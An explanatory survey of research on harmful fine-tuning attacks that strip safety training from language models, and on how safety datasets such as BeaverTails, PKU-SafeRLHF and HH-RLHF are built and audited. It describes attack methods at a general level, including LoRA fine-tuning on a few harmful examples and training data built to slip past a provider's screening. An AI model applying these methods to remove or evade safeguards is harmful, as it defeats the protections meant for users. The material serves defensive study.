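# Curating safety-alignment data to withstand harmful fine-tuning

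## How later fine-tuning undoes safety training

Safety data are the examples that teach a large language model to respond safely to harmful requests. Most pair a harmful prompt with a safe response, usually a refusal. Others give two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Developers train the model on these data before releasing it. Many users then fine-tune the released model on their own data for a task such as customer service or sorting reviews. This can make the model stop refusing harmful requests, even when nobody intends it. Researchers who work on curating safety data study which examples, in what amount and wording, teach a model to keep refusing after fine-tuning.

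### Training methods

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, an objective that does not favour refusing a harmful request over answering it. Developers teach the model to refuse such requests afterwards, in the alignment stage.

The plainest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts, attaches to each the response that the model ought to give, and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more likely. For m examples with prompts uᵢ and target responses aᵢ, training looks for the change Δθ in the weights θ that minimises

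−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

the summed negative log-probability of the targets. The formula is indifferent to what the targets contain. A refusal and a harmful answer enter it in the same way, so anyone who can supply new targets can train the model in the opposite direction.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank two or more responses to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns to predict these rankings, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. This process trains for safety when raters rank safe responses above harmful ones.

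Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same kind of comparison without the reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a fixed copy of the model from before training. Many academic safety experiments use DPO because it is simpler to run than RLHF.

Each of these methods can update every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this memory use. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the new weight matrix as W₀ + (α/r)BA, where α is a scaling constant. The original matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training changes only the two thin matrices B and A, whose shared inner dimension r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the original. This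 saving lets people customise a model, or remove its safeguards, with much less memory.

### The experiment that most studies share

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024), a survey of the field, describes a two-stage pipeline in which a provider aligns a pretrained model on a safety dataset, then fine-tunes it on data that a user uploads. *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu et al., 2025) adds a step before alignment to select the safety data. After fine-tuning, researchers send the model harmful prompts, and a judge, usually another model, labels each response safe or unsafe. The share of unsafe responses is the harmful rate, which many papers call the harmful score or attack success rate.

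*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) uses θ₀ for the base weights, θ_safe for the weights after training on the safety set, and θ* for the weights after then training on the user's set. The poison ratio p is the share of the user's set that consists of harmful prompts with harmful answers. Fine-tuning is harmful if p is above zero and benign if p is zero.

One of the survey's own experiments shows the typical procedure. Huang and colleagues started with the version of Meta's seven-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B that had no safety training, so that they could align it themselves and track the loss on their safety data. They trained it for 50 passes (epochs) over 1,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and then for 20 epochs over 1,000 examples from SST2, a sentiment-classification task, with varying shares of harmful examples mixed in. The model's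 harmful rate rose with the share of harmful examples. Its accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed, so a user who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem. The aligned model resisted slightly better than an unaligned one, but a large enough share of harmful examples broke its alignment too.

A provider could repeat the alignment after every fine-tuning job. According to the survey, providers usually do not, because training on a large safety set again for each customer costs too much and may damage the performance that the customer wanted.

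### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat directly. Both models already had extensive safety training. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmful rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

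| Later fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents. For Llama-2, it took five weight updates. The examples did not overlap with the test instructions, so the models had generalised from a few examples to harmful requests in general.

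The damage from Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, was the less expected half of the result. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its earlier training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Huang and colleagues saw almost no rise in the harmful rate after fine-tuning on sentiment data alone, perhaps partly because they used a low learning rate. They had chosen it partly because it kept the harmful rate from rising much. But their task and training method also differed, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

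### Recent models and services

Newer open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five models of three to eight billion parameters from the Phi, Llama and Qwen families on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. Attack success rates rose from between 0.3% and 8.7% to between 96% and 97% for all five. On other sets of test prompts, the average harmful score after harmful fine-tuning ranged from 0.31 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the measured loss of safety depends heavily on the prompts used.

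Tian and colleagues got similar figures, 97% to 98%, on harmful cybersecurity requests after training three models with LoRA on 300 harmful pairs. On one of the models, a code model from the Qwen family, a set of general harmful instructions weakened refusals of malicious-code requests more than two harmful sets about code did. Harmful data from one field can therefore weaken refusals in another.

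In *TamperBench*, the broadest test, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning. For each combination of model and attack, they searched over 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark by no more than a tenth. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores how compliant, specific and convincing a response to a harmful request is, from 0 to 1. The worst case exceeded 0.74 for every model. These results reflect a determined attacker who tries many settings, and one careless training run would often do less harm. Size gave no protection in two further trials, where harmful LoRA training raised the harm score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. No model with more than 70 billion parameters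 was tested.

Benign fine-tuning also weakens safety, but less than harmful fine-tuning does. Hossain and colleagues report an average of 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after benign training, against 0.85 after malicious training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did.

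The evidence on commercial services is thinner and older. In *No, of Course I Can!* (2025), OpenAI's service blocked an openly harmful training set for GPT-4o but accepted a less obvious one, which led to a 57% attack success rate. OpenAI paid a bounty for the report, and the result is weak evidence about its safeguards in late 2026. OpenAI is also closing the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, it told developers on May 7, 2026 that the availability of self-serve fine-tuning would change. A user quotes the notice in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Under the quoted terms, existing active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and nobody can after that.

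### Immediate safety and durability

An aligned model's harmful rate right after the alignment stage measures its immediate safety. Durability is how well the safe behaviour survives later fine-tuning, and reporting it requires both the final harmful rate and the increase from the rate before that fine-tuning.

Suppose that two developers align the same base model on different safety data, and that both models then go through identical later fine-tuning.

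| | After alignment | After later fine-tuning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

Anyone who tests only before release will choose model A, even though model B is safer after fine-tuning and loses less safety. Looking only at the rise can also mislead, because a model that goes from 70% to 75% has lost very little safety but was unsafe to begin with.

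Models with similar harmful rates after alignment can differ much more after further fine-tuning. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) aligned Qwen2.5-7B several times, using different safe responses as training targets. One version's harmful rate rose from 31.0% after alignment to 71.3% after further fine-tuning, while another's rose from 34.1% to 59.5%. Given the spread between runs, the initial gap could be noise, but the final gap of 12 points is too large for that. A test before release would have given no hint of the later gap.

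Harmful response rates from different papers are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues count a response as harmful if it scores at least 3 out of 5, while Qi and colleagues require a 5, so the same answer can be harmful in the first paper and pass in the second. Comparisons are safest within a single experiment. A low harmful rate also means little if the model has stopped learning or refuses everything, so most studies also report accuracy on the user's task, and some test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

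### Who controls what

How much protection the safety data must provide on their own depends on where the later fine-tuning takes place. In a fine-tuning service, the user controls little besides the uploaded data. The provider runs the training, chooses the settings, and can screen the data and mix in its own safety examples.

Screening fine-tuning data works best when the harm is explicit. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful answers through OpenAI's moderation tool, it flagged 21, while their GPT-4 judge flagged all 100. Neither flagged a set of ten conversations with no explicitly harmful content, yet training on that set raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca also contain nothing for a filter to flag.

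The developer of a downloadable model has none of these controls. Whoever holds the weights chooses the data, the learning rate and the number of steps, and can skip any protective measure the developer recommends. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during or after fine-tuning assume central control over it. With open weights, the developer can rely only on protections put in place before release.

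### From the algorithm to the data

Most work on the earlier alignment stage has changed the training algorithm. Vaccine, for example, perturbs the model's internal representations during alignment so that refusals become less sensitive to later shifts. RepNoise adds noise to the representations of harmful examples. Booster penalises weights that would let a simulated harmful update make quick progress, and TAR simulates later fine-tuning during alignment. All four methods need a safety dataset, but this work largely did not try to improve it.

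Hossain and colleagues re-implemented seven alignment-stage defences and found that none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Against a much weaker attack, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps, a carefully tuned Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it did much worse on the two Llama models. Although such defences can help against mild or accidental damage, they have not stopped a determined attacker, which leaves room for another approach.

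Early results suggested that the data matter too. In Qi and colleagues' experiments with benign fine-tuning, refusals eroded more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories in both models. They suggested that the safety data may have covered these categories less well, although they allowed that the pretraining text might be responsible instead. Liu and colleagues later showed the effect of the data directly by holding the algorithm constant. Under T-Vaccine, a lighter variant of Vaccine, the harmful rate after harmful fine-tuning was 64.3% with 1,000 safety examples and 51.3% with 5,000. They also found that randomly chosen examples worked less well than the same number of deliberately chosen ones.

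## What safety datasets such as BeaverTails contain

The 1,000 safety examples in Huang and colleagues' experiment came from BeaverTails, a public dataset that Peking University researchers released in 2023 and that is often used in research on harmful fine-tuning. It consists of short, mostly provocative questions, each with several answers. Human annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe given its question, then ranked the answers to each question. A model aligned on these data learns to give the kinds of answers the annotators favored, including those they misjudged.

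### The making of BeaverTails

*BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from more than 28,000 red-team prompts, which people write to provoke a model into a harmful answer. The prompts came from red-teaming conversations collected by the AI company Anthropic and from Safety-Prompts, a collection for testing Chinese language models. The researchers kept only the opening question of each conversation and added context where a question was too short to make sense. The prompts average about 14 words.

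Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model that Stanford researchers built from Meta's Llama, generated the responses in BeaverTails. BeaverTails used a high sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes output more random, so that the model would answer the same question in different ways. Alpaca-7B had weak safeguards and often complied with harmful requests, so the dataset has plenty of both safe and unsafe answers.

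A contractor picked 70 annotators from about 200 candidates, using a test on which they had to match the researchers' own answers at least 90% of the time. At first, annotators judged safety and ranked the responses in a single pass. This went badly, and the researchers rejected every batch from the first two weeks. People disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer could be harmless, and about how an assistant should handle contested subjects such as gun control. Ji and colleagues then split the work into two stages:

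1. An annotator checks a question and its answer against 14 harm categories. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
2. An annotator sees one question with several answers, already marked safe or unsafe, and ranks the answers twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must come before every unsafe one.

The categories include hate speech, violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and child abuse, but also political controversy and misinformation about ethics, law or safety. Some categories overlap, so a question-answer pair can fall under several. Ji and colleagues report that child abuse and animal abuse are underrepresented, so a small random sample may contain hardly any examples of them.

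Agreement in the quality checks rose by about 15% after the split. Over two months, it went from 60–70% to around 90%, the level at which the researchers accepted a batch.

They published the dataset in two sizes.

| | BeaverTails-30k | BeaverTails-330k |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 7,774 | 16,851 |
| Distinct question-answer pairs | 30,207 | 99,734 |
| Annotated pairs, counting repeats | 30,207 | 333,963 |
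| Share marked safe | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| Comparisons for each of the two rankings | 30,144 | 361,903 |

The number in the larger BeaverTails version's name is misleading because it is the number of annotations, not of distinct question-answer pairs. Each distinct pair appears more than three times on average, labeled by a different annotator each time. A random sample can therefore contain the same pair more than once, possibly with conflicting labels. The repeats also let researchers keep only the pairs on which the annotators agreed.

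In the larger version, annotators agreed on the safety label 81.7% of the time, compared with about 51% if they had assigned labels at random in the dataset's proportions. Agreement on the rankings was much closer to chance, at 62.4% for helpfulness and 60.9% for harmlessness, where guessing between two answers would give about 50%. The low figure for harmlessness is surprising because the rules already determine the order whenever one answer is safe and the other is not.

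### A label for the pair

Annotators label the question and answer as a pair, because a harmless question can receive an unsafe answer. In an example from their guidelines, someone asks whether drink-driving is illegal, and the answer says that it is but advises driving slowly when doing it. That pair is unsafe. A question about how to shoplift without getting caught seeks help with a crime, but the pair is safe if the answer only warns that theft is illegal and has serious consequences. Ji and colleagues call this risk neutralisation, because the answer removes the risk in the question.

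Tools that react to individual words cannot make this distinction. When Ji and colleagues tested Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, it flagged many exchanges because the question contained explicit language, even when human judges, GPT-4 and their own model all found the answer harmless.

Safe responses in BeaverTails include more than refusals. Under the guidelines, a flat refusal is safe, but an answer that adds advice, facts or legal grounds is safer still. A balanced summary of a political dispute counts as safe, and so does a list of inoffensive slang words. A plainly false answer can also count as safe. One example in the guidelines pairs a question about the events of January 6 with an account of a Ukrainian election, and the pair is safe because the error has no bearing on safety, law or morality.

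A researcher who keeps only the pairs labeled safe gets a mix of refusals, warnings, advice and ordinary answers. Some of these responses may be poor, since the high sampling temperature sometimes produced garbled text. Anyone who wants to train a model on refusals alone has to filter the safe pairs again or write new responses. The safety labels also can't be used to determine whether refusals withstand harmful fine-tuning longer than other safe responses.

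### Separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness

Ji and colleagues collected separate rankings of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a separate model on each. A single ranking would have forced each annotator to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the resulting label would not have shown how they decided. For example, detailed instructions for making an illegal drug would be both the most helpful answer to a request for them and the most harmful.

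The reward model R learns to score helpful answers highly. The cost model C learns to give harmful answers a high score, and its training minimises

−E[log σ(C(h) − C(l))] − E[log σ(s · C(x))],

where E is the average over the data, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and h and l are the more and less harmful of two pairs. In the last term, x is any single pair, with s = +1 if it is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. The comparison between h and l teaches the model to order answers by harm, while the last term places the boundary between safe and unsafe at a cost of zero. On held-out data, the sign of the cost matched the safety label for 95.6% of pairs, but the order matched the annotators' ranking only 74.4% of the time. The rankings were also where the annotators disagreed most.

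Ji and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with a method called Safe RLHF, which solves

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of E[−R + λC].

θ stands for the language model's weights, and λ for how heavily training penalizes harmful answers. While the average harm score stays above zero, λ rises, which increases the penalty until the model's answers are safe on average.

As a test of the design, GPT-4 compared several fine-tuned versions of Alpaca-7B with the original and judged which was more helpful and which was more harmless. The table gives the share of comparisons each fine-tuned version won. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

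| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Two rankings, Safe RLHF | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Helpfulness ranking, with cost taken from 14 harm classifiers | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| One combined ranking, PPO | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, PPO | 64.9% | 66.2% |

The version with harm classifiers had one for each category and used their highest probability as the cost. It did much worse on harmlessness than the version with a cost model trained on rankings, so the rankings helped despite their noise. Separating the two rankings seems to have helped as well, but this is less certain. The version with one combined ranking also used a different algorithm, so the data alone may not account for the 14-point gap in harmlessness. All these scores measure immediate safety.

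### Three uses in fine-tuning research

Beyond its original purpose, BeaverTails is useful in research on harmful fine-tuning, where its safe pairs serve as training data in the alignment stage. Preference training can also use the rankings. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) treated the two rankings in a 10,000-example subset as separate preference datasets and used them to train a series of models that weigh harmlessness against helpfulness differently.

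Researchers use the unsafe pairs as the harmful examples in simulated fine-tuning attacks. When Ji and colleagues released the dataset, they warned that someone could use it to train a harmful assistant, which these experiments do under controlled conditions. Every prompt in the smaller version has at least three responses, which can have different labels, so splitting the dataset by label can put the same prompt in both the safety data and the attack data. Researchers can avoid this by splitting it by prompt instead.

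The dataset's third use is to train a judge. Ji and colleagues used the safety labels to train a moderation model that reads a question and its answer together and decides whether the pair is safe. Researchers commonly use the released version, Beaver-Dam-7B, to compute the harmful rate because it runs locally and costs less than sending thousands of responses to a commercial model.

The BeaverTails paper tested the moderation model on answers from four language models to 140 red-team prompts, ten for each category, and compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4 and human annotators. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more often than the moderation model did. All three judges largely agreed about the answers from Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which were usually safe, but agreed less about those from the two Alpaca models, which were often unsafe. A model that has lost its safeguards through fine-tuning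 behaves more like Alpaca, so the moderation model may be least reliable on the models researchers most need it to judge. It also depends on the same dataset that supplies the training and attack data, which makes its measurements harder to trust.

### PKU-SafeRLHF

The Peking University group published a larger successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024). It contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 comparisons. It replaces the 14 harm categories with 19, including cybercrime, human trafficking, copyright and threats to national security.

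Each unsafe pair also has a severity level. Minor harm causes slight discomfort or limited damage that people can deal with themselves. Moderate harm can injure individuals or break the law, and requires help from the authorities or professionals. Severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. Under privacy, for instance, accidentally revealing a friend's phone number is minor and leaking millions of health records is severe, whereas BeaverTails gives both cases the same label.

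Language models wrote 78% of the prompts, working from human examples and written safety guidelines for each category. The responses came from Alpaca-7B and from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same instruction data. To get distinct answers to each prompt, they generated ten candidates for the second response, kept the three least similar to the first, and discarded garbled ones. They report 32% less garbled or unclear text than in BeaverTails.

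GPT-4 suggested labels with an explanation, and human annotators then made their own decisions. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed 82.3% of the time, close to the 83.8% agreement between annotators and researchers. Annotators may lean towards a label they have just been shown, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 81.7% agreement in BeaverTails, where no model made suggestions.

Ji and colleagues aligned three Alpaca models separately on BeaverTails and the new dataset, then compared each aligned model with its own starting point. The original Alpaca-7B had a harmlessness win rate of 83.7% with BeaverTails and 86.5% with the new data. For the Llama 2 version, the rates were 63.8% and 94.0%. They attribute the improvement to the quality of the new data. But all the BeaverTails responses came from the original Alpaca-7B, the one model for which the two datasets performed almost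 equally well. Safety data may work better when the responses resemble what the model itself would write, which would explain part of the difference.

The new dataset also includes a combined ranking, which allows a second comparison with separate rankings. Models trained on the separate rankings scored 0.4 to 5.7 points higher in harmlessness than those trained on the combined one. This is well below the 14 points in the earlier experiment, and the algorithms differed again. Separate rankings seem to have a real but modest advantage.

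A new moderation model trained on these labels classified pairs as safe or unsafe with 93% accuracy, compared with 88% for Meta's Llama Guard 2. The new model probably had an advantage because the test came from the same group as its training labels. It was weaker at grading severity and found fewer than half of the pairs with minor harm.

### HH-RLHF

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), from 2022, has quite different labels, which compare pairs of responses. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), crowdworkers created the data by holding conversations with a language model. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, they asked for advice or assistance and picked the better of two responses. For the harmless part, they tried to draw out harmful responses and marked the more harmful of the two. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition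 of harm, to get varied conversations.

The labels in the harmless part are therefore purely relative. If both responses are harmful, the less harmful one still becomes the preferred response. Chehbouni and colleagues read a random 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 preferred conversations and sorted them by what the model had done:

- In 11.8%, the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
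- In 44.5%, it failed to give a useful answer, for example by repeating the question, asking for more information or producing nonsense.
- In 43.7%, it gave a harmful answer, which the crowdworker had preferred only because the alternative was worse.

This matters most for supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, because nearly half of them would train the model to give harmful answers. With DPO, the model can still learn something from the less harmful of two bad answers, but many implementations, including that of Chehbouni and colleagues, begin with this kind of supervised fine-tuning.

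The lack of a definition also affected the prompts. Some crowdworkers asked about violent crimes, while others tried to provoke the model with a question about alphabet soup. Without severity labels, both count equally in training.

| Dataset | Size | Source of responses | Labels | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-330k (2023) | 99,734 distinct pairs; 361,903 comparisons per ranking | Alpaca-7B | Safe or unsafe; 14 categories; separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
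| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | 265,000 pairs; 166,800 comparisons | Alpaca models from three Llama generations | Safe or unsafe; 19 categories; three severity levels; separate and combined rankings | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part (2022) | About 42,000 comparisons | Models in conversation with crowdworkers | Which of two responses is more harmful | MIT |

The licence for the Peking University datasets allows only non-commercial use, so a company cannot simply train a commercial model on them. HH-RLHF's MIT licence allows commercial use.

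### Label errors

Even a small share of wrong labels could matter in safety data. If 5% of the pairs marked safe were unsafe, a safety set of 1,000 such pairs would contain 50 harmful answers, five times as many as Qi and colleagues needed to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. The 950 good examples would counteract them, so the effect would be much weaker than that of an attack, but the developer would still be training the model on the behavior the safety data is meant to prevent.

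*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2023) presents an automatic method for finding such errors. The method converts each conversation into a vector that represents its meaning and assumes that a conversation and its nearest neighbours have the same true class. Under this assumption, if their labels differ, at least one is wrong. The method uses the pattern of these differences across the dataset to estimate a matrix T, whose entries give the probability that an example of one true class received the label of another. It then flags the examples whose labels least match those of their neighbours.

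Perfect labels would make T the identity matrix I. Zhu and colleagues measure the credibility of a dataset with K classes as

1 − ‖T − I‖ / √(2K),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 for perfect labels and 0 if every label is wrong. The table gives it as a percentage, before and after the algorithm corrected the labels that it had flagged.

| Dataset | Labels flagged as wrong | Credibility before | Credibility after |
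|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 7.0% | 86.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF, an earlier release from the same group | 4.5% | 88.4% | 92.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% | 50.0% | 76.7% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% | 81.9% | 87.5% |

The high error rates for the Anthropic data come partly from how the audit assigned labels. Zhu and colleagues split each comparison in the Harmless data into one "harmless" and one "harmful" conversation, which mislabels one of them whenever both are harmful. In the Red-Team data, they split long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. The Peking University datasets already had a label for each question-answer pair, so their error rates better reflect the annotators' work.

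The number of flagged labels is only a rough guide to the number of wrong ones. For BeaverTails, the estimated matrix implies that between 11% and 15% of the pairs in each class have the wrong label, which suggests that the algorithm missed many errors. It can also flag correct labels. Zhu and colleagues had human annotators check its output only on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels. The annotators found 415 wrong labels among 1,000 flagged examples and 189 among 1,000 unflagged ones. The algorithm's error rates on conversations could be higher or lower.

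To test whether cleaning helps, Zhu and colleagues trained two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. With cleaned BeaverTails labels, BERT's accuracy rose from 88.4% to 92.1%. But the test labels had also changed, which could have made the test easier. On test examples where the original and corrected labels agreed, the gain was only 0.4 points for BERT and 1.0 for GPT-2. Cleaning made a large difference only for the Harmless data, where BERT improved from 48%, the level of guessing, to 63% on the same kind of test.

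These classifiers only label text, so the experiment does not show how a chat model aligned on the cleaned data would respond to harmful requests. Chehbouni and colleagues came closer by training three small language models on HH-RLHF with DPO and testing their behaviour immediately after alignment. They found that training on these data can cause over-refusal that differs between demographic groups. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part of the dataset, where the prompts are mostly provocations.

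Neither audit tested whether label errors make safety training easier to undo. To test this, researchers would have to align one copy of a model on the original labels and another on corrected ones, then fine-tune both in the same way.

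## How much safety data, and which examples are forgotten first

Safety datasets are tiny compared with pretraining data, which can run to trillions of tokens. According to one theory, this imbalance is why later fine-tuning undoes safety training so easily. If the theory is right, collecting more safety examples may help less than developers hope, and knowing which examples a model forgets first becomes more important.

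### The compression theory

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data. A standard coding scheme needs −log₂ p bits to store a token to which the model assigns probability p, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training lowers the total number of bits, so a model that predicts a dataset better also compresses it better. But a model of limited size cannot compress everything well, and if it has to fit several datasets at once, it saves the most space by fitting the largest.

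The theory involves three datasets. D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ the much smaller safety set, and D₃ the still smaller set for later fine-tuning. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, where |D| is the size of a dataset. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, on a scale that makes the two comparable. If k is very large and l very small, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the later data grow, the model's fit to the safety data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. With a million times more pretraining text than safety data, the effect on the safety data is about a million times larger, give or take that constant.

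Ji and colleagues use "elasticity" to mean a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour, and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both springs, so the stiffer one stretches less. Each spring represents a dataset. Its stiffness corresponds to the dataset's size, and its stretch corresponds to the distance between the model's output distribution and the dataset's.

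The proof needs strong assumptions. All text consists of binary tokens, and the model exactly captures the probabilities of token sequences up to a length that grows with its size. The three datasets are independent, and the probabilities of their responses follow Pareto distributions with the same parameters, so a few responses are common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory. A more serious limitation may be that the theorem leaves out the order of training. It describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, but real fine-tuning comes last and usually includes neither pretraining text nor safety data.

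The theorem also establishes the size of the effect more clearly than its direction. Ji and colleagues define γ as a constant minus the compressed length per token, so a higher γ is better, but they interpret a rise in γ as damage. The claim that later fine-tuning harms the safety data most therefore depends on their experiments.

### Experiments with more safety data

The theorem compares two datasets within one model, so it does not predict whether a model aligned on 10,000 safety examples will stay safe longer than one aligned on 1,000. Ji and colleagues tested this by training copies of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe pairs from BeaverTails. They then trained these copies on 100 to 2,000 unsafe pairs and scored the answers with a cost model. The copies with more safe data started out safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others.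 The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model is far from its pretraining behaviour and returns to it quickly, then changes little once it is close.

In other experiments, by contrast, models aligned on more safety data were less harmful after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' T-Vaccine model had a lower harmful rate after harmful fine-tuning when they aligned it on more examples. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, measured final harmful rates of 76%, 67% and 64% with 1,000, 5,000 and 7,700 safety examples, although fine-tuning raised the rate more with the larger sets.

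The largest safety sets come from Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*. They aligned Llama-2-7B with DPO on 22,500 to 65,600 examples from HH-RLHF, then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 33% of the time with the smallest safety set and 15% with the largest. They used only 100 test prompts, but an 18-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

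More safety data therefore seem to lower the final harmful rate in most cases, even if the model loses more of the safety it started with. Ji and colleagues' result is the exception, and the studies differ in too many ways to show why. Quantity alone does not stop an attack, since Perin and colleagues' model trained on 65,600 safety examples still reached a 63% attack success rate after fine-tuning on a small, openly harmful set. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports that adding too many safety examples to the later fine-tuning data made models reject harmless queries.

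Ji and colleagues also compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones lost safety faster at first and more slowly later. Checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern when pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. The TinyLlama result fits the theorem better, because more pretraining text makes k larger, whereas k does not depend on model size. They also found elasticity in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but tested it only on the sentiment of film reviews.

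### Whether models return to pretraining behaviour

A fast decline does not by itself show that the model is moving back towards pretraining. Ji and colleagues tested for this by saving a model at three points during ordinary fine-tuning and collecting its answers at each point. They then trained the earlier versions on the later answers and the later versions on the earlier answers. Training loss was lower when going back in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, but such a consistent direction across three models and three datasets is unlikely to be due to chance.

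Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, provide more direct evidence from benign fine-tuning. They ranked the examples in Dolly by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example pushes the model's weights, and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from either the top or the middle of the ranking. Attack success rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the top examples, but only to 5.8% with the middle ones. The model trained on the top examples also ended up closer to the pretrained model's output distribution and further from the aligned model's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved the same way.

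Larger gradients move the weights further in any direction, so they could damage safety even without pointing towards the pretrained weights. Bach and colleagues compared the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained ones and found a modest match in some final-layer weights and none in the middle layers.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the fast reversal without relying on the amount of pretraining text. In their analysis, it depends on how safe the model currently is and how varied its answers are. In the simplest case, where training on one token does not affect the scores of others, the rebound force is

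−s Σᵢ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σᵢ bᵢ².

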